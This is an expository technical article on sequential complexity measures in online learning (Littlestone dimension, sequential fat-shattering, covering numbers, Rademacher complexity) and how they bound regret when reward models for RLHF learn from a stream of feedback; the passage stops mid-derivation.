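# Sequential complexity measures for online learning of real-valued reward models

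## What does it mean to learn a reward model from a stream of feedback?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, that estimates how much a person would like the answer. Developers of large language models fit such functions to human judgements and then train the language model to write answers with a high reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its simplest version, people judge one batch of answers and the developers fit the reward model once. But production teams rarely stop after one pass, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep revising both the preference data and the reward models. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates offline RLHF, which uses only data collected before training, from online RLHF, in which new judgements arrive during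 training.

Online learning theory suits such a stream because it studies predictors that receive data one item at a time, and it makes no assumption about how the data are generated. Its sequential complexity measures depend only on the set of candidate reward functions. They measure how much more error than the best candidate a learner must accumulate on the worst possible stream. Nick Littlestone introduced the first such measure in 1988 for yes-or-no predictions, and the measures for real-valued predictions, such as rewards, developed from it.

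### The protocol and two kinds of feedback

Take an assistant whose developers want a reward model that scores answers between 0 and 1. Learning goes in rounds, and round t has four steps:

1. An input x_t arrives, here a prompt together with an answer.
2. The reward model predicts a score ŷ_t.
3. A rater returns the feedback y_t.
4. The model updates, and the next round begins.

The horizon T is the number of rounds. The model predicts ŷ_t before y_t arrives, so every prediction is tested on fresh data.

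The protocol does not require the inputs to be independent draws from one distribution. In online RLHF they are not, because the language model that writes the answers has learned from earlier feedback. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built such a loop at Google DeepMind. A language model with 9 billion parameters samples sixteen answers to each prompt, a rater chooses between two of them picked at random, and both the reward model and the language model are updated after every 64 choices. A more elaborate variant, which also tracks uncertainty about the reward, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The rater was a simulator, a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the saving has yet to be demonstrated with human raters.

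Feedback is either a scalar rating, such as 0.8, or a comparison, which shows only that answer A beat answer B. Comparisons fit the same four steps. The input is a prompt with two answers, the prediction is the probability that A wins, and y_t is 1 if A wins and 0 if B does.

To get from rewards to a probability of winning, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. With r for the reward, it reads

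P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and A wins with probability 0.73. A difference of 3 raises this to 0.95. Rewards of 102 and 101 again give 0.73, since only the difference enters. More generally, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone leaves every preference unchanged. A single comparison also hides how strongly the rater felt. Under Bradley-Terry the strength of a preference shows only in how often A wins.

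### Loss, regret and the learner's assumptions

A loss function ℓ(ŷ, y) puts a price on each prediction. Three of them matter for reward models:

- absolute loss, |ŷ − y|;
- squared loss, (ŷ − y)²;
- log loss, −y ln ŷ − (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ), for outcomes y that are 0 or 1.

Suppose the model predicts that A will win with probability 0.73. If A wins, the absolute loss is 0.27, the squared loss 0.07 and the log loss 0.31. If B wins, they are 0.73, 0.53 and 1.31. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and it has no upper limit. A prediction of 0.99 for A followed by a win for B gives a log loss of 4.6. Most reward models trained on comparisons use log loss. Asghari and colleagues update their reward model along the gradient of the log probability of the chosen answer, and *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses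 log loss to update a linear reward model one comparison at a time.

Raters contradict each other and themselves, so a large total loss need not be the learner's fault. Online learning therefore compares the learner with a benchmark. Let F be the function class, that is, the set of candidate reward functions. The learner's regret is

Regret_T = Σ_t ℓ(ŷ_t, y_t) − min over f in F of Σ_t ℓ(f(x_t), y_t),

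the total loss minus that of the best single function in F, chosen in hindsight. (With comparisons, f(x_t) stands for the Bradley-Terry probability that the candidate reward function implies.) If the learner's absolute losses over 10,000 ratings add up to 1,300 and the best function's to 1,200, the regret is 100, or 0.01 per round. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, count a class as online learnable if some learner's regret grows more slowly than T whatever the adversary does. The adversary is an imaginary opponent who picks inputs and feedback with full knowledge of the past.

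Minimax regret is the regret of the best possible learner against the worst possible sequence. Wu and Szpankowski (2024), in *Minimax Value of Online Learning Games*, write it for predictions in [0, 1] as a chain of alternating moves:

sup over x_1, inf over ŷ_1, sup over y_1, …, sup over x_T, inf over ŷ_T, sup over y_T of Regret_T.

In each of T rounds, the adversary picks an input, the learner makes a prediction, and the adversary sets the feedback. The adversary tries to make the final regret large, and the learner tries to make it small. An upper bound on the regret when both play optimally proves that some learner achieves that bound, even if no one has found an explicit algorithm. A lower bound proves that no update rule can guarantee less regret.

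The smallest achievable regret depends on how the feedback relates to F. The feedback is *exactly realizable* if some function in F produces every label without error. It is *realizable in the mean* if the labels are noisy but their conditional mean given the input is a function in F. For comparisons, this means that the Bradley-Terry model holds with a reward function from the class. In the *agnostic* case, the learner assumes nothing about this relationship. The DeepMind simulator is a borderline case. It draws its choices from a Bradley-Terry model, so a true reward function exists, but that function is a much larger network than the 9-billion-parameter model being trained, which may not be able to represent it.

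A *proper* learner predicts with a member of F in each round, while an *improper* learner may use other predictors, such as a weighted average of several members, though its regret is still relative to F alone.

### Littlestone's mistake bound

The real-valued theory extends a binary one, in which predictions and labels are 0 or 1 and the loss is the number of mistakes. In the running example, the rater now approves or rejects each answer. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies the exactly realizable case and begins with the halving algorithm, which keeps all functions that agree with the feedback so far and predicts by majority vote. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining functions, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|F| mistakes on a finite class F.

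However, a class can be much easier to learn than its size suggests. For the class of all functions that approve exactly one of 2²⁰ inputs, the bound allows 20 mistakes, but the halving algorithm makes at most one because it predicts rejection until the approved input appears.

Littlestone's exact answer uses a complete binary tree of depth d. Each internal node holds an input and has one branch for the label 0 and one for the label 1. The inputs that follow the two branches may differ, so the tree can represent a stream in which each input depends on earlier labels. The class F *shatters* the tree if, for each of the 2^d paths from root to leaf, some function in F gives every input on the path the label of the branch taken. The Littlestone dimension, Ldim(F), is the depth of the deepest tree that F shatters.

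An adversary can use such a tree to force mistakes. It presents the root, declares the learner's prediction wrong, moves along the branch of the declared label, and repeats. After d rounds a deterministic learner has made d mistakes, and by the definition of shattering, some function in F agrees with all the feedback. Randomizing helps the learner little, because an adversary who follows a random path still forces d/2 mistakes on average.

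The Standard Optimal Algorithm attains the bound:

1. Keep the set V of functions in F that agree with all feedback so far.
2. When x_t arrives, split V into V₀, the functions with value 0 at x_t, and V₁, those with value 1.
3. Predict the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension.
4. When y_t arrives, keep the part that agrees with it.

The algorithm makes at most Ldim(F) mistakes, however long the stream, because each mistake lowers the dimension of V by at least 1. To see this, suppose V has dimension k. If V₀ and V₁ both had dimension k, joining their shattered trees under a new root x_t would give a shattered tree of depth k + 1, which contradicts the choice of k. So at least one part has a smaller dimension. The algorithm predicts the label whose part has the larger dimension, so a mistake leaves it with a part of dimension at most k − 1. The algorithm is in general improper,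 since its rule for labelling inputs need not match any function in F. It also requires a lot of computation, because it has to compute Littlestone dimensions repeatedly.

### When no function fits the labels

Real raters are noisy, so exact realizability is a strong assumption. Without it, the order of moves matters. Suppose F contains only "always approve" and "always reject", and the adversary can choose the label after seeing a binary prediction. The adversary can then make the learner err in all T rounds, while one of the two constants errs in at most T/2, so the regret is at least T/2. The usual remedy is to fix the label y_t before the prediction ŷ_t is visible and to let the learner randomize. This is a mild condition for reward models because raters do not normally see the predicted score.

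Under this rule Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, proved that the Littlestone dimension governs the agnostic case too. Their learner takes advice from a large pool of "experts". Each expert runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm but reverses its prediction in a preset list of at most Ldim(F) rounds. For any f in F, one of these lists contains precisely the rounds in which the algorithm would err if f were the truth, and the expert with that list reproduces f on the whole stream. The pool has at most about T^Ldim(F) members, even when F is infinite. The learner then predicts at random in proportion to the experts' weights and shrinks the weight of each expert that errs. With N experts this standard scheme has expected regret at most √(½ T ln N), which gives

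√(Ldim(F) · T / 8) ≤ minimax regret ≤ √(½ · Ldim(F) · T · ln T).

In the lower-bound proof, the adversary walks down a shattered tree, staying at each node for T/Ldim(F) rounds. It chooses each round's label by coin toss, then takes the branch that matches the majority label at that node. The learner cannot predict the tosses, but the best function in hindsight benefits from the chance imbalance between the labels.

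The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of order √(ln T). Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) removed this factor in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, showing that the optimal regret is of order √(Ldim(F) · T).

If a function in F is right except for random noise, the learner can guarantee far less regret. Ben-David and colleagues assume each label flips with probability at most γ < ½ and bound the regret by Ldim(F) · ln T / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))). With dimension 10, a million rounds and a quarter of the labels flipped, this bound is about 1,030, compared with about 8,300 for their bound with arbitrary labels. The gap widens with T because the bound for random noise grows like ln T, while the bound for arbitrary labels grows roughly like √T.

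### Thresholds: easy from samples, impossible from a stream

An adversarial stream can be much harder to learn from than independent data, even when the class F is very simple. For example, let x be the fraction of an answer's claims that carry a citation, and suppose the rater approves when x exceeds some unknown θ in [0, 1]. F then contains one function for each θ.

The standard complexity measure for independent data is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that F can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because a single input can get either label, but when there are two inputs, the smaller cannot be approved while the larger is rejected. A modest random sample is therefore enough to learn θ well.

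The Littlestone dimension of the same class is infinite. The adversary keeps an interval of values that θ could still have, presents its midpoint, and contradicts the learner:

| Round | Input x_t | Prediction | Feedback | θ now lies in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | approve | reject | [0.5, 1] |
| 2 | 0.75 | reject | approve | [0.5, 0.75) |
| 3 | 0.625 | approve | reject | [0.625, 0.75) |
| 4 | 0.6875 | approve | reject | [0.6875, 0.75) |

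The interval halves in each round but never becomes empty, so some threshold fits all the feedback even though the learner errs in every round. If each label is instead set by a coin toss, randomized learners also err in half the rounds on average, and the regret is T/2.

Rakhlin and Sridharan use a coin-tossing bisection of this kind in *On Martingale Extensions of Vapnik–Chervonenkis Theory with Applications to Online Learning*. They attribute the difficulty to the adversary's unlimited precision combined with how little information a yes-or-no response carries. In the example, the answer in round 10 must already contain at least 1,024 claims. If there were only 1,024 possible thresholds, the dimension would fall to 10.

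Rakhlin and Sridharan propose replacing the jump with a ramp. For example, the score could rise steadily from 0 to 1 over a stretch of length 0.1. Once the adversary has narrowed θ to an interval of length 0.001, any two ramps with θ in that interval differ by at most 0.01 at every input. The adversary can keep bisecting, but each further error is tiny.

### Why counting mistakes fails for scores

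A count of mistakes does not reflect how small the errors have become. If a mistake is any prediction that differs from the feedback, predicting 0.79 for a rating of 0.80 counts the same as predicting 0.10. When ratings are noisy and on a fine scale, nearly all predictions are mistakes, including those of the best function in F. The learner's regret, measured in mistakes, is therefore close to zero even if its predicted scores are poor.

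Counting mistakes can also make an easy class seem impossible to learn. Let F contain every function whose value at each input is either 0.499 or 0.501. Past ratings then give no information about a new input, F shatters trees of any depth, and an adversary can make the learner wrong in every round. Yet a learner that always predicts 0.5 is always within 0.001 of the correct value. For scores, a branching of the tree should count only if the values on its two sides differ by at least α, so the dimension depends on α.

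## How is a mistake bound extended to real-valued predictions?

For real-valued scores, each node of a Littlestone tree needs a dividing value as well as the minimum gap α between its two sides. Rakhlin and colleagues use both to define the sequential fat-shattering dimension.

### The sequential fat-shattering dimension

An *input tree* of depth d is Littlestone's tree with signs on the branches instead of labels. A path through it is a list of signs ε = (ε_1, …, ε_d), where +1 means "go right" and −1 means "go left". The input at level t, written x_t(ε), depends only on the signs before t. A *witness tree* has the same shape, with a real number s_t(ε) at every node. The class F *α-shatters* the input tree if there is a witness tree such that

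for every path ε, some f in F satisfies ε_t · (f(x_t(ε)) − s_t(ε)) ≥ α/2 at every level t.

With a witness value of 0.5 and α = 0.2, functions assigned to the right branch score the input at least 0.6, and those assigned to the left branch score it at most 0.4. The sequential fat-shattering dimension, fat_α(F), is the depth of the deepest tree that F α-shatters. It never increases as α grows. For example, the class of all functions whose values are all 0.499 or 0.501 has infinite dimension for α up to 0.002 and dimension 0 for any larger α.

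Littlestone's algorithm extends to real-valued predictions when the feedback is exactly realizable. Let V be the set of functions that agree with the feedback so far, with fat_α(V) = k. When x_t arrives, the functions in V that score it at most z and those that score it at least z + α cannot both have dimension k. If they did, their trees could be joined, as in Littlestone's argument, under a root with witness value z + α/2, and V would have dimension at least k + 1. The learner finds the lowest z at which the functions scoring x_t at most z have dimension k, and predicts z + α/2. If the true score differs from this prediction by α or more, the remaining functions have dimension at most k − 1. The learner therefore errs by α or more in at most fat_α(F) rounds, however long the stream.

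An adversary can also use a shattered tree to force errors. At each node it picks the side of the witness value opposite the prediction, so the prediction misses the score of every remaining function by at least α/2. This works if the feedback reveals only which side the score is on. An exact score may reveal much more about f, so exact labels need a finer dimension.

For functions with values 0 and 1, fat_α equals the Littlestone dimension at every scale α between 0 and 1. If F shatters a tree in Littlestone's sense, it also α-shatters that tree, with 1/2 as every witness value. Conversely, if F α-shatters a tree, the functions for paths that go right at a node have a larger value there than the functions for paths that go left. With only two values available, these must be 1 and 0, so F also shatters the tree in Littlestone's sense.

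If all nodes on a level share one input and one witness value, the tree is a list of d inputs with d dividing values. The definition then becomes the ordinary fat-shattering dimension, the counterpart of the VC dimension for real-valued functions and independent data. An example in *A Gapped Scale-Sensitive Dimension and Lower Bounds for Offset Rademacher Complexity* (Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin, 2025) shows that each level must share its witness value as well as its input. The example's domain has a single input, so a function is a number between −1 and 1. The ordinary dimension is 1 for α < 1, but the sequential dimension is at least log₂(1/α), rounded down, because witness values that differ within a level can repeatedly bisect the range of possible numbers.

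Jia and colleagues also study a *gapped* dimension that removes this effect. Each node has two target values at least α apart, and a function must be within β of the target on its branch. For the single-input class, this dimension is 1 whenever 2β < α, because a number close to one target cannot later be close to two targets that are far apart.

### A worked example: ramps in place of thresholds

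Let x again be the fraction of an answer's claims that carry a citation. The ramp f_θ gives a score of 0 up to x = θ, then rises with slope L until it reaches 1 at x = θ + 1/L, and stays at 1 after that. The class F contains one ramp for each θ in [0, 1].

An upper bound on the dimension comes from counting functions. Take two functions that realize different paths of a shattered tree, and look at the node where their paths part. One scores the input at least s + α/2 and the other at most s − α/2, so they differ by at least α there. A tree of depth d has 2^d paths, and F must therefore contain 2^d functions of which any two differ by at least α at some input. The largest possible number of such functions is the packing number of F in the sup norm (the norm that measures the largest difference over all inputs). This gives, for any class,

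2^(fat_α(F)) ≤ packing number of F at scale α.

Moving θ by δ changes a ramp's score by at most Lδ at any input. If every two ramps in a set differ by at least α at some input, their values of θ are therefore at least α/L apart. Since θ lies in [0, 1], the set contains at most L/α + 1 ramps. For L = 10 and α = 0.1, this limit is 101. A dimension of 7 would require 2⁷ = 128 such ramps, so the dimension is at most 6.

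The following tree attains 6. Every witness value is 0.05, so functions going left have score 0 and functions going right have score at least 0.1. If the remaining values of θ form an interval with midpoint m, the next input is m + 0.005. Ramps with θ at most m − 0.005 give it a score of at least 0.1, and ramps with θ at least m + 0.005 give it a score of 0. The root input is 0.505, and the inputs below it are 0.2525 on the right and 0.7575 on the left. Each branching removes the middle 0.01 of the interval and splits the rest in half. The length falls from 1 to 0.495, 0.243, 0.116, 0.053, 0.022 and 0.006, which is too short for a seventh branching because that would need a length of at least 0.01.

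The same construction works for other slopes and scales, and the dimension is log₂(L/α + 1), rounded down:

| Slope L | Width of the ramp | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 6 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 9 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 13 | 16 |
| threshold | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The sequential dimension is small even for a very steep ramp and is infinite only for the jump. The ordinary fat-shattering dimension is 1 in every row because increasing θ never increases the score at any input. Two inputs therefore cannot score "high, low" under one ramp and "low, high" under another with the same dividing values.

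### Linear reward functions

Many reward models compute a list of features x from the prompt and answer and take a weighted sum. Let F be the set of functions f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ whose weight vector w has Euclidean length at most r, and let every input have length at most 1. Then fat_α(F) is of order r²/α², regardless of the number of features.

For the upper bound, suppose F α-shatters a tree of depth d. Add up the d inequalities along a path and average over paths chosen by fair coin tosses. The left side of the sum contains the terms ε_t · s_t(ε), which average to zero because s_t(ε) depends only on earlier tosses. What remains is

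dα/2 ≤ average of max over w of ⟨w, Σ_t ε_t x_t(ε)⟩ ≤ r · average length of Σ_t ε_t x_t(ε).

The average squared length of the last sum is at most d, because each of the d squares is at most 1 and the cross terms average to zero, again because each toss is independent of everything before it. The average length is therefore at most √d. This gives dα/2 ≤ r√d, so d ≤ 4r²/α².

For the lower bound, let the inputs be d perpendicular unit vectors, one per level, and set all witness values to 0. The weight vector (α/2) Σ_t ε_t x_t realizes the path ε, and its length is (α/2)√d, which is at most r as long as d ≤ 4r²/α². So the dimension is exactly 4r²/α², rounded down, if there are at least that many features. With r = ½ and a constant ½ added so that scores lie between 0 and 1, it is 100 at α = 0.1 and 10,000 at α = 0.01. (The constant shifts the witness values and changes nothing else.)

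When the model has few features, the packing argument can give a better bound. For n features, the packing number is at most (1 + 2r/α)^n, so the dimension is at most n · log₂(1 + 2r/α). At α = 0.01 and r = ½, a model with 20 features has dimension at most 133, far below 10,000.

The sequential fat-shattering dimension of linear functions also depends on the norm used to measure the weights. Martínez-Rubio and Guzmán (2026), in *Stable Movement for Nondual Lipschitz Convex Optimization*, use this dimension to bound how far a point must move to stay inside a shrinking convex set. Their proof shows that if the weights have ℓ_q norm at most r and the inputs have dual norm at most 1, the dimension is at least of order (r/α)^max(q, 2), given enough features. This lower bound grows like 1/α⁴ for q = 4, compared with 1/α² for q = 2.

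### Sequential covering numbers

With a finite pool of N experts, a learner can keep its regret over T rounds within about √(T ln N). Most classes of reward functions are infinite, so we approximate every function in F with a finite set of predictions. For independent data, it would be enough to approximate each function's values on a list of T inputs. In a stream, later inputs can depend on earlier outcomes, so the approximations are trees of predictions.

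A set V of real-valued trees of depth T is a *sequential α-cover* of F on an input tree if, for every f in F and every path ε, some tree v in V satisfies

( (1/T) Σ_t |v_t(ε) − f(x_t(ε))|^p )^(1/p) ≤ α.

The exponent p sets how errors in different rounds combine. The average error must be at most α if p = 1, the root mean square error if p = 2, and the error in every round if p = ∞. The *sequential covering number* N_p(α, F, T) is the size of the smallest cover on the worst input tree of depth T, and the *sequential entropy* is its logarithm.

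The choice of v may depend on the path as well as on f, which can make covers much smaller. Take an input tree of depth 20 whose inputs all differ, and a class of 2¹⁹ = 524,288 functions, each equal to 1 at a different node on the last level and 0 everywhere else. Along any path, a function takes the value 0 for 19 rounds and then either 0 or 1, so two prediction trees cover the class without error. One has 0 at every node, and the other has 1 throughout the last level and 0 above it.

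Rakhlin and colleagues bound the covering number through the dimension. For functions with values in [−1, 1],

N_∞(α, F, T) ≤ (2eT/α)^(fat_α(F)).

The proof rounds the scores to a grid of k + 1 values, with k about 2/α, and works down from the root of the input tree. Let d be the dimension of the rounded class, with a required gap of two grid steps, and split the class by the value its functions take at the root. Two parts whose values are two or more steps apart cannot both have dimension d, by the argument of joining trees. So at most two parts keep dimension d, and they have neighbouring values. A single prediction halfway between these values serves both. Each of the other parts, at most k in number, has dimension at most d − 1 and gets its own prediction. Writing N(d, T) for the required number of trees, one obtains

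N(d, T) ≤ N(d, T − 1) + k · N(d − 1, T − 1).

A path enters only one of the left and right subtrees, so their covering trees can be joined in pairs and the sizes of the two covers do not multiply. The recursion gives N(d, T) ≤ Σ_{i≤d} C(T, i) · k^i, where C(T, i) is the number of ways to pick i rounds out of T. Each covering tree follows a default rule except in at most d rounds, where it takes one of k other values. The experts of Ben-David and colleagues, which reverse a default prediction in a preset list of rounds, are the case k = 1. In that case the bound is the sequential counterpart of the Sauer-Shelah lemma, which limits how many ways a class of given VC dimension can label T points.

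The bound can be very loose. For ramps with L = 10, α = 0.1 and T = 10,000, it gives an entropy of about 79. But fifty ramps, with θ at 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99, come within 0.1 of every ramp at every input, so the true entropy is at most ln 50, or about 3.9. The formula is most useful for classes that have no such simple grid. For the linear class with scores between 0 and 1, it gives an entropy of about 1,320, regardless of the number of features.

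### Covers that do not grow with the horizon

The factor T in the bound is unavoidable if the error must be small in every round. *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma* (Shao and Tao, 2026) illustrates this with a class of Littlestone dimension 1, which contains the zero function and the functions that equal 1 at one whole number and 0 elsewhere. On the stream 1, 2, …, T, these functions produce T + 1 different patterns. No sequence of predictions can stay less than ½ away from two of them in every round, so each pattern needs its own expert. If only the average error counts, a single expert that always predicts 0 suffices once T is large, because it errs in at most one of the T rounds.

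This suggests that for finite p the covering number need not depend on T. For independent data and binary classes, David Haussler proved in 1995 that (C/δ)^d functions, where C is a constant, are enough to approximate every function in a class of VC dimension d on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. Proofs of this kind start from a largest possible set of functions that are pairwise far apart. This set is a cover because any function far from all of its members could be added to it. The argument fails on a tree because two functions may be far apart on one path and close on another, and well-separated sets chosen path by path need not combine into one small set of trees.

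Block, Dagan and Rakhlin (2021), in *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning*, use *fractional covers* to avoid the difficulty. They replace the finite set V with a probability distribution over prediction trees. The distribution is a fractional cover of size γ if, for every f and every path, a tree drawn from it is close to f on that path with probability at least 1/γ. Drawing the trees of an ordinary cover of size N with equal probability gives a fractional cover of size N. When closeness is measured by root mean square error, they prove that the smallest fractional cover has size at most (C/α)^(3·fat_{cα}(F)), where C and c are universal constants, so the bound does not depend on T.

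The proof turns the recursion for the Sauer-Shelah bound into a random procedure. At each node, the tree uses the default prediction with probability 1 − q. With probability q, it uses another grid value chosen at random and continues in the corresponding part of the class, which has a smaller dimension. Matching a given function on a given path takes at most d such exceptions. With q = d/T and m grid steps, the chance of drawing d particular exceptions in d particular rounds is about (d/(mT))^d. But a fraction δ of the rounds may be wrong, so an exception can occur later than it should. This leaves about (δT/d)^d acceptable placements. The product is (δ/m)^d, which does not depend on T. A wrong round can add m² to the squared error on the grid, so δ must be of order 1/m². Then δ/m is of order 1/m³, which gives the exponent 3.

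Fractional covers are enough for chaining, the technique that turns entropy into regret bounds, but they do not directly give a finite pool of experts. Shao and Tao explain that a random sample of γ · ln(M/ζ) trees covers M given function-path pairs with probability at least 1 − ζ. There are 2^T paths, so covering them all reintroduces a factor of T through the logarithm, and the number of functions may be infinite.

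The result of Shao and Tao is a finite cover that avoids this. A *causal expert* in their sense is a rule whose prediction in round t depends only on the inputs x_1, …, x_t and never on the feedback. They fix one finite family of such experts before the stream begins, and for every stream and every f in F, some expert in the family must be within α of f in the average with exponent p. This is a stronger demand than a sequential cover, whose trees may be tailored to the whole input tree, including branches the stream never takes. For functions with values in [0, 1], every finite p ≥ 1, every α below ½ and every T, they prove that

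(C/α^p)^(fat_{α/32}(F))

experts are enough, where C is a universal constant.

The construction begins with the real-valued version of Littlestone's algorithm. With access to the scores of f, an expert would need at most d corrections, each of which lowers the dimension of the set of remaining functions. Since experts receive no feedback, the family contains one expert for every possible schedule of when corrections occur and in which direction, and one of these schedules is right for f. The number of schedules grows like T^d. The proof removes the dependence on T by allowing corrections only in a random sample of rounds, whose size depends only on d and α. This is enough because a few badly predicted rounds have little effect on the average error.

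Making one sample work for all functions introduces a factor of (log R)^d, where R = 16/α^p. Using several independent samples reduces this factor to log R. To remove the remaining log R, the proof keeps only schedules with at most d − 1 corrections and attaches spare experts to them. A spare expert copies the schedule's predictions until the sampled corrections have singled out one function, then predicts that function's values exactly. Random assignment prevents too many functions from needing spares of the same schedule. A game-theoretic argument converts the random construction into a fixed family.

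The matching lower bound uses geometry over finite fields. The smallest instructive case has 16 points and 20 lines of four points each, and any two lines share at most one point. Each line defines a function that equals 1 on its points and 0 elsewhere. This class has Littlestone dimension 2 because two points determine a line, but any two of its functions differ on at least 6 of the 16 points. If the stream cycles through the points repeatedly, no expert can have an average error below 3/16 for two lines at once, so a cover with that accuracy needs at least 20 experts. Shao and Tao extend this to higher dimensions and larger fields. For each d, they obtain a single binary class of Littlestone dimension d that needs more than (1/(4α))^(pd) experts for every α below ¼ once T is large enough. The exponent pd is therefore optimal in general, though particular classes such as the ramps need far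 fewer experts.

Shao and Tao claim to settle three open questions. The case p = 2 answers a question of Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari about covers whose size is independent of T. The case p = 1 answers a question of Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues about approximate covers of binary classes, as well as the "dynamic Haussler problem" of Malliaris and Moran. These claims are provisional, because the paper is a recent preprint with a long and intricate proof. It proves that the experts exist but gives no efficient way to compute them.

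| Bound | Error that must be small | When the cover is chosen | Size at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhlin and colleagues | every round | for a given input tree | (2eT/α)^(fat_α) |
| Block and colleagues | root mean square | for a given input tree, as a distribution | (C/α)^(3·fat_{cα}) |
| Shao and Tao | average with finite exponent p | before any input | (C/α^p)^(fat_{α/32}) |

The new bound does not depend on T, but it can still be larger than the older one in practice because it uses the dimension at a finer scale. The finer scale makes no difference for binary classes, whose dimension is the same at every scale up to 1. For the ramps with L = 10 and α = 0.1, it raises the dimension from 6 to 11. For linear functions with scores between 0 and 1, dividing α by 32 multiplies the dimension by 1,024, from 100 to 102,400 if there are enough features. Even with C = 1, the new bound on the entropy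 for p = 2 then exceeds 470,000, compared with 1,320 from the older bound at T = 10,000. The older bound is larger only when T exceeds e^4,700.

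## Why does sequential Rademacher complexity bound the regret?

The dimension fat_α and the covering numbers describe a function class at one chosen scale. Sequential Rademacher complexity combines all scales into one number for each horizon T. Under absolute loss, this number is within a factor of 2 of the minimax regret per round.

### Correlation with random signs

Take an input tree x of depth T and toss a fair coin for each of the signs ε_1, …, ε_T. Rakhlin and colleagues define

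R_T(F, x) = average over ε of max over f in F of (1/T) Σ_t ε_t f(x_t(ε)),

and R_T(F) is the largest value of R_T(F, x) over all input trees. (For infinite classes, "max" means the least upper bound.) The signs are pure noise, so a function chosen in advance has no correlation with them on average. A class with a single function therefore has complexity 0. The complexity is large if, for almost any outcome of the tosses, F contains some function with high scores where the sign was +1 and low scores where it was −1.

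The signs in ε represent labels that an adversary sets by coin toss. The adversary knows the earlier tosses when it chooses the next input, so it can pick one on which the functions that fit those tosses still disagree. This is why the input x_t(ε) depends on the signs before round t. Ordinary Rademacher complexity, which is used for independent data, has the same formula, but its inputs are fixed before any toss.

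Two rounds are enough to show the difference between a fixed list of inputs and inputs that depend on earlier signs. Let F be the thresholds from the citation example, with value 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. With the fixed list 0.25, 0.75, no threshold approves the first input and rejects the second. The largest sum Σ_t ε_t f(x_t) over f in F is 2 for the signs (+1, +1), 1 for (−1, +1) and 0 for the other two outcomes, so the average is 0.375 per round. If the first input is instead 0.5, and the second is 0.25 after +1 and 0.75 after −1, then on every path some threshold approves exactly the inputs with sign +1. The signs (+1, −1) now also give a sum of 1, which raises the average to 0.5 per round.

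For thresholds, the gap between ordinary and sequential Rademacher complexity widens as the horizon T grows. The ordinary complexity falls like 0.8/√T and is about 0.008 at T = 10,000, while the sequential complexity is 0.5 for every T.

### From a game to random signs

The proof that R_T bounds the regret first removes the learner from the game and then turns the adversary's labels into coin tosses.

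In the game that defines minimax regret, let the adversary draw each label y_t from a distribution p_t of its choice. This does not change the value of the game, since p_t may put all its weight on one label.

The minimax theorem now allows the learner and the adversary to swap the order of their moves without changing the value. It applies because the expected loss is convex in ŷ_t and linear in p_t, and ŷ_t lies in a bounded interval. (If the loss is not convex, the learner randomizes and the theorem applies to the distribution of its predictions.) After the swap, the adversary announces p_t and the learner predicts with knowledge of it. For example, in one round with labels 0 and 1 under absolute loss, a learner who moves first can predict 0.5 and lose 0.5 whatever the label. If the adversary moves first, it can announce a fair coin, and every prediction between 0 and 1 then has an expected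 loss of 0.5.

Exchanging the moves from round T back to round 1 gives a game in which the adversary picks x_t and p_t in each round and the final payoff is

Σ_t min over ŷ of E_t ℓ(ŷ, y_t) − min over f in F of Σ_t ℓ(f(x_t), y_t),

where E_t averages over y_t drawn from p_t. For any f in F, the prediction f(x_t) cannot have a smaller expected loss than the best ŷ. Putting f(x_t) in its place therefore gives an upper bound on the payoff:

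max over f in F of Σ_t [ E_t ℓ(f(x_t), y_t) − ℓ(f(x_t), y_t) ].

The learner's predictions no longer appear in the bound. For a fixed f, each term averages to zero given the past, like the gain from a fair bet, so the sum is a *martingale* and is typically of order √T in size. The bound is much larger than that only if F is so rich that, for nearly every draw of the random signs, some function in F has a sum much larger than √T.

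The next step, symmetrization, draws a second label y′_t from the same distribution p_t as y_t. The expected loss E_t ℓ(f(x_t), y_t) is the average of ℓ(f(x_t), y′_t), and moving this average outside the maximum can only increase the bound. Each term is now ℓ(f(x_t), y′_t) − ℓ(f(x_t), y_t). Because the two labels have the same distribution, we can swap them or not according to a fair coin flip ε_t, and a swap reverses the sign of the term.

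In a stream, later inputs depend on earlier labels, so a swap could change those inputs too. The argument still works because the bound allows the adversary to see both labels before choosing its best continuation. Its possible gain from the remaining rounds depends only on the differences accumulated so far, so the sign can be random in every round.

Finally, replace each random pair of labels with the worst possible pair. Only the signs are still random. The adversary's later choices may depend on earlier signs, so they form a tree. Each difference has two terms, and each of these contributes at most one copy of the complexity. Hence

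minimax regret / T ≤ 2 R_T(ℓ∘F),

where ℓ∘F, the loss class, contains the functions (x, y) ↦ ℓ(f(x), y).

For many losses, a bound in terms of F itself is available. Suppose ℓ is convex in the prediction and L-Lipschitz, which means that moving the prediction by δ changes the loss by at most Lδ. A convex function lies above its tangent lines, so

ℓ(ŷ_t, y_t) − ℓ(f(x_t), y_t) ≤ s_t · (ŷ_t − f(x_t)),

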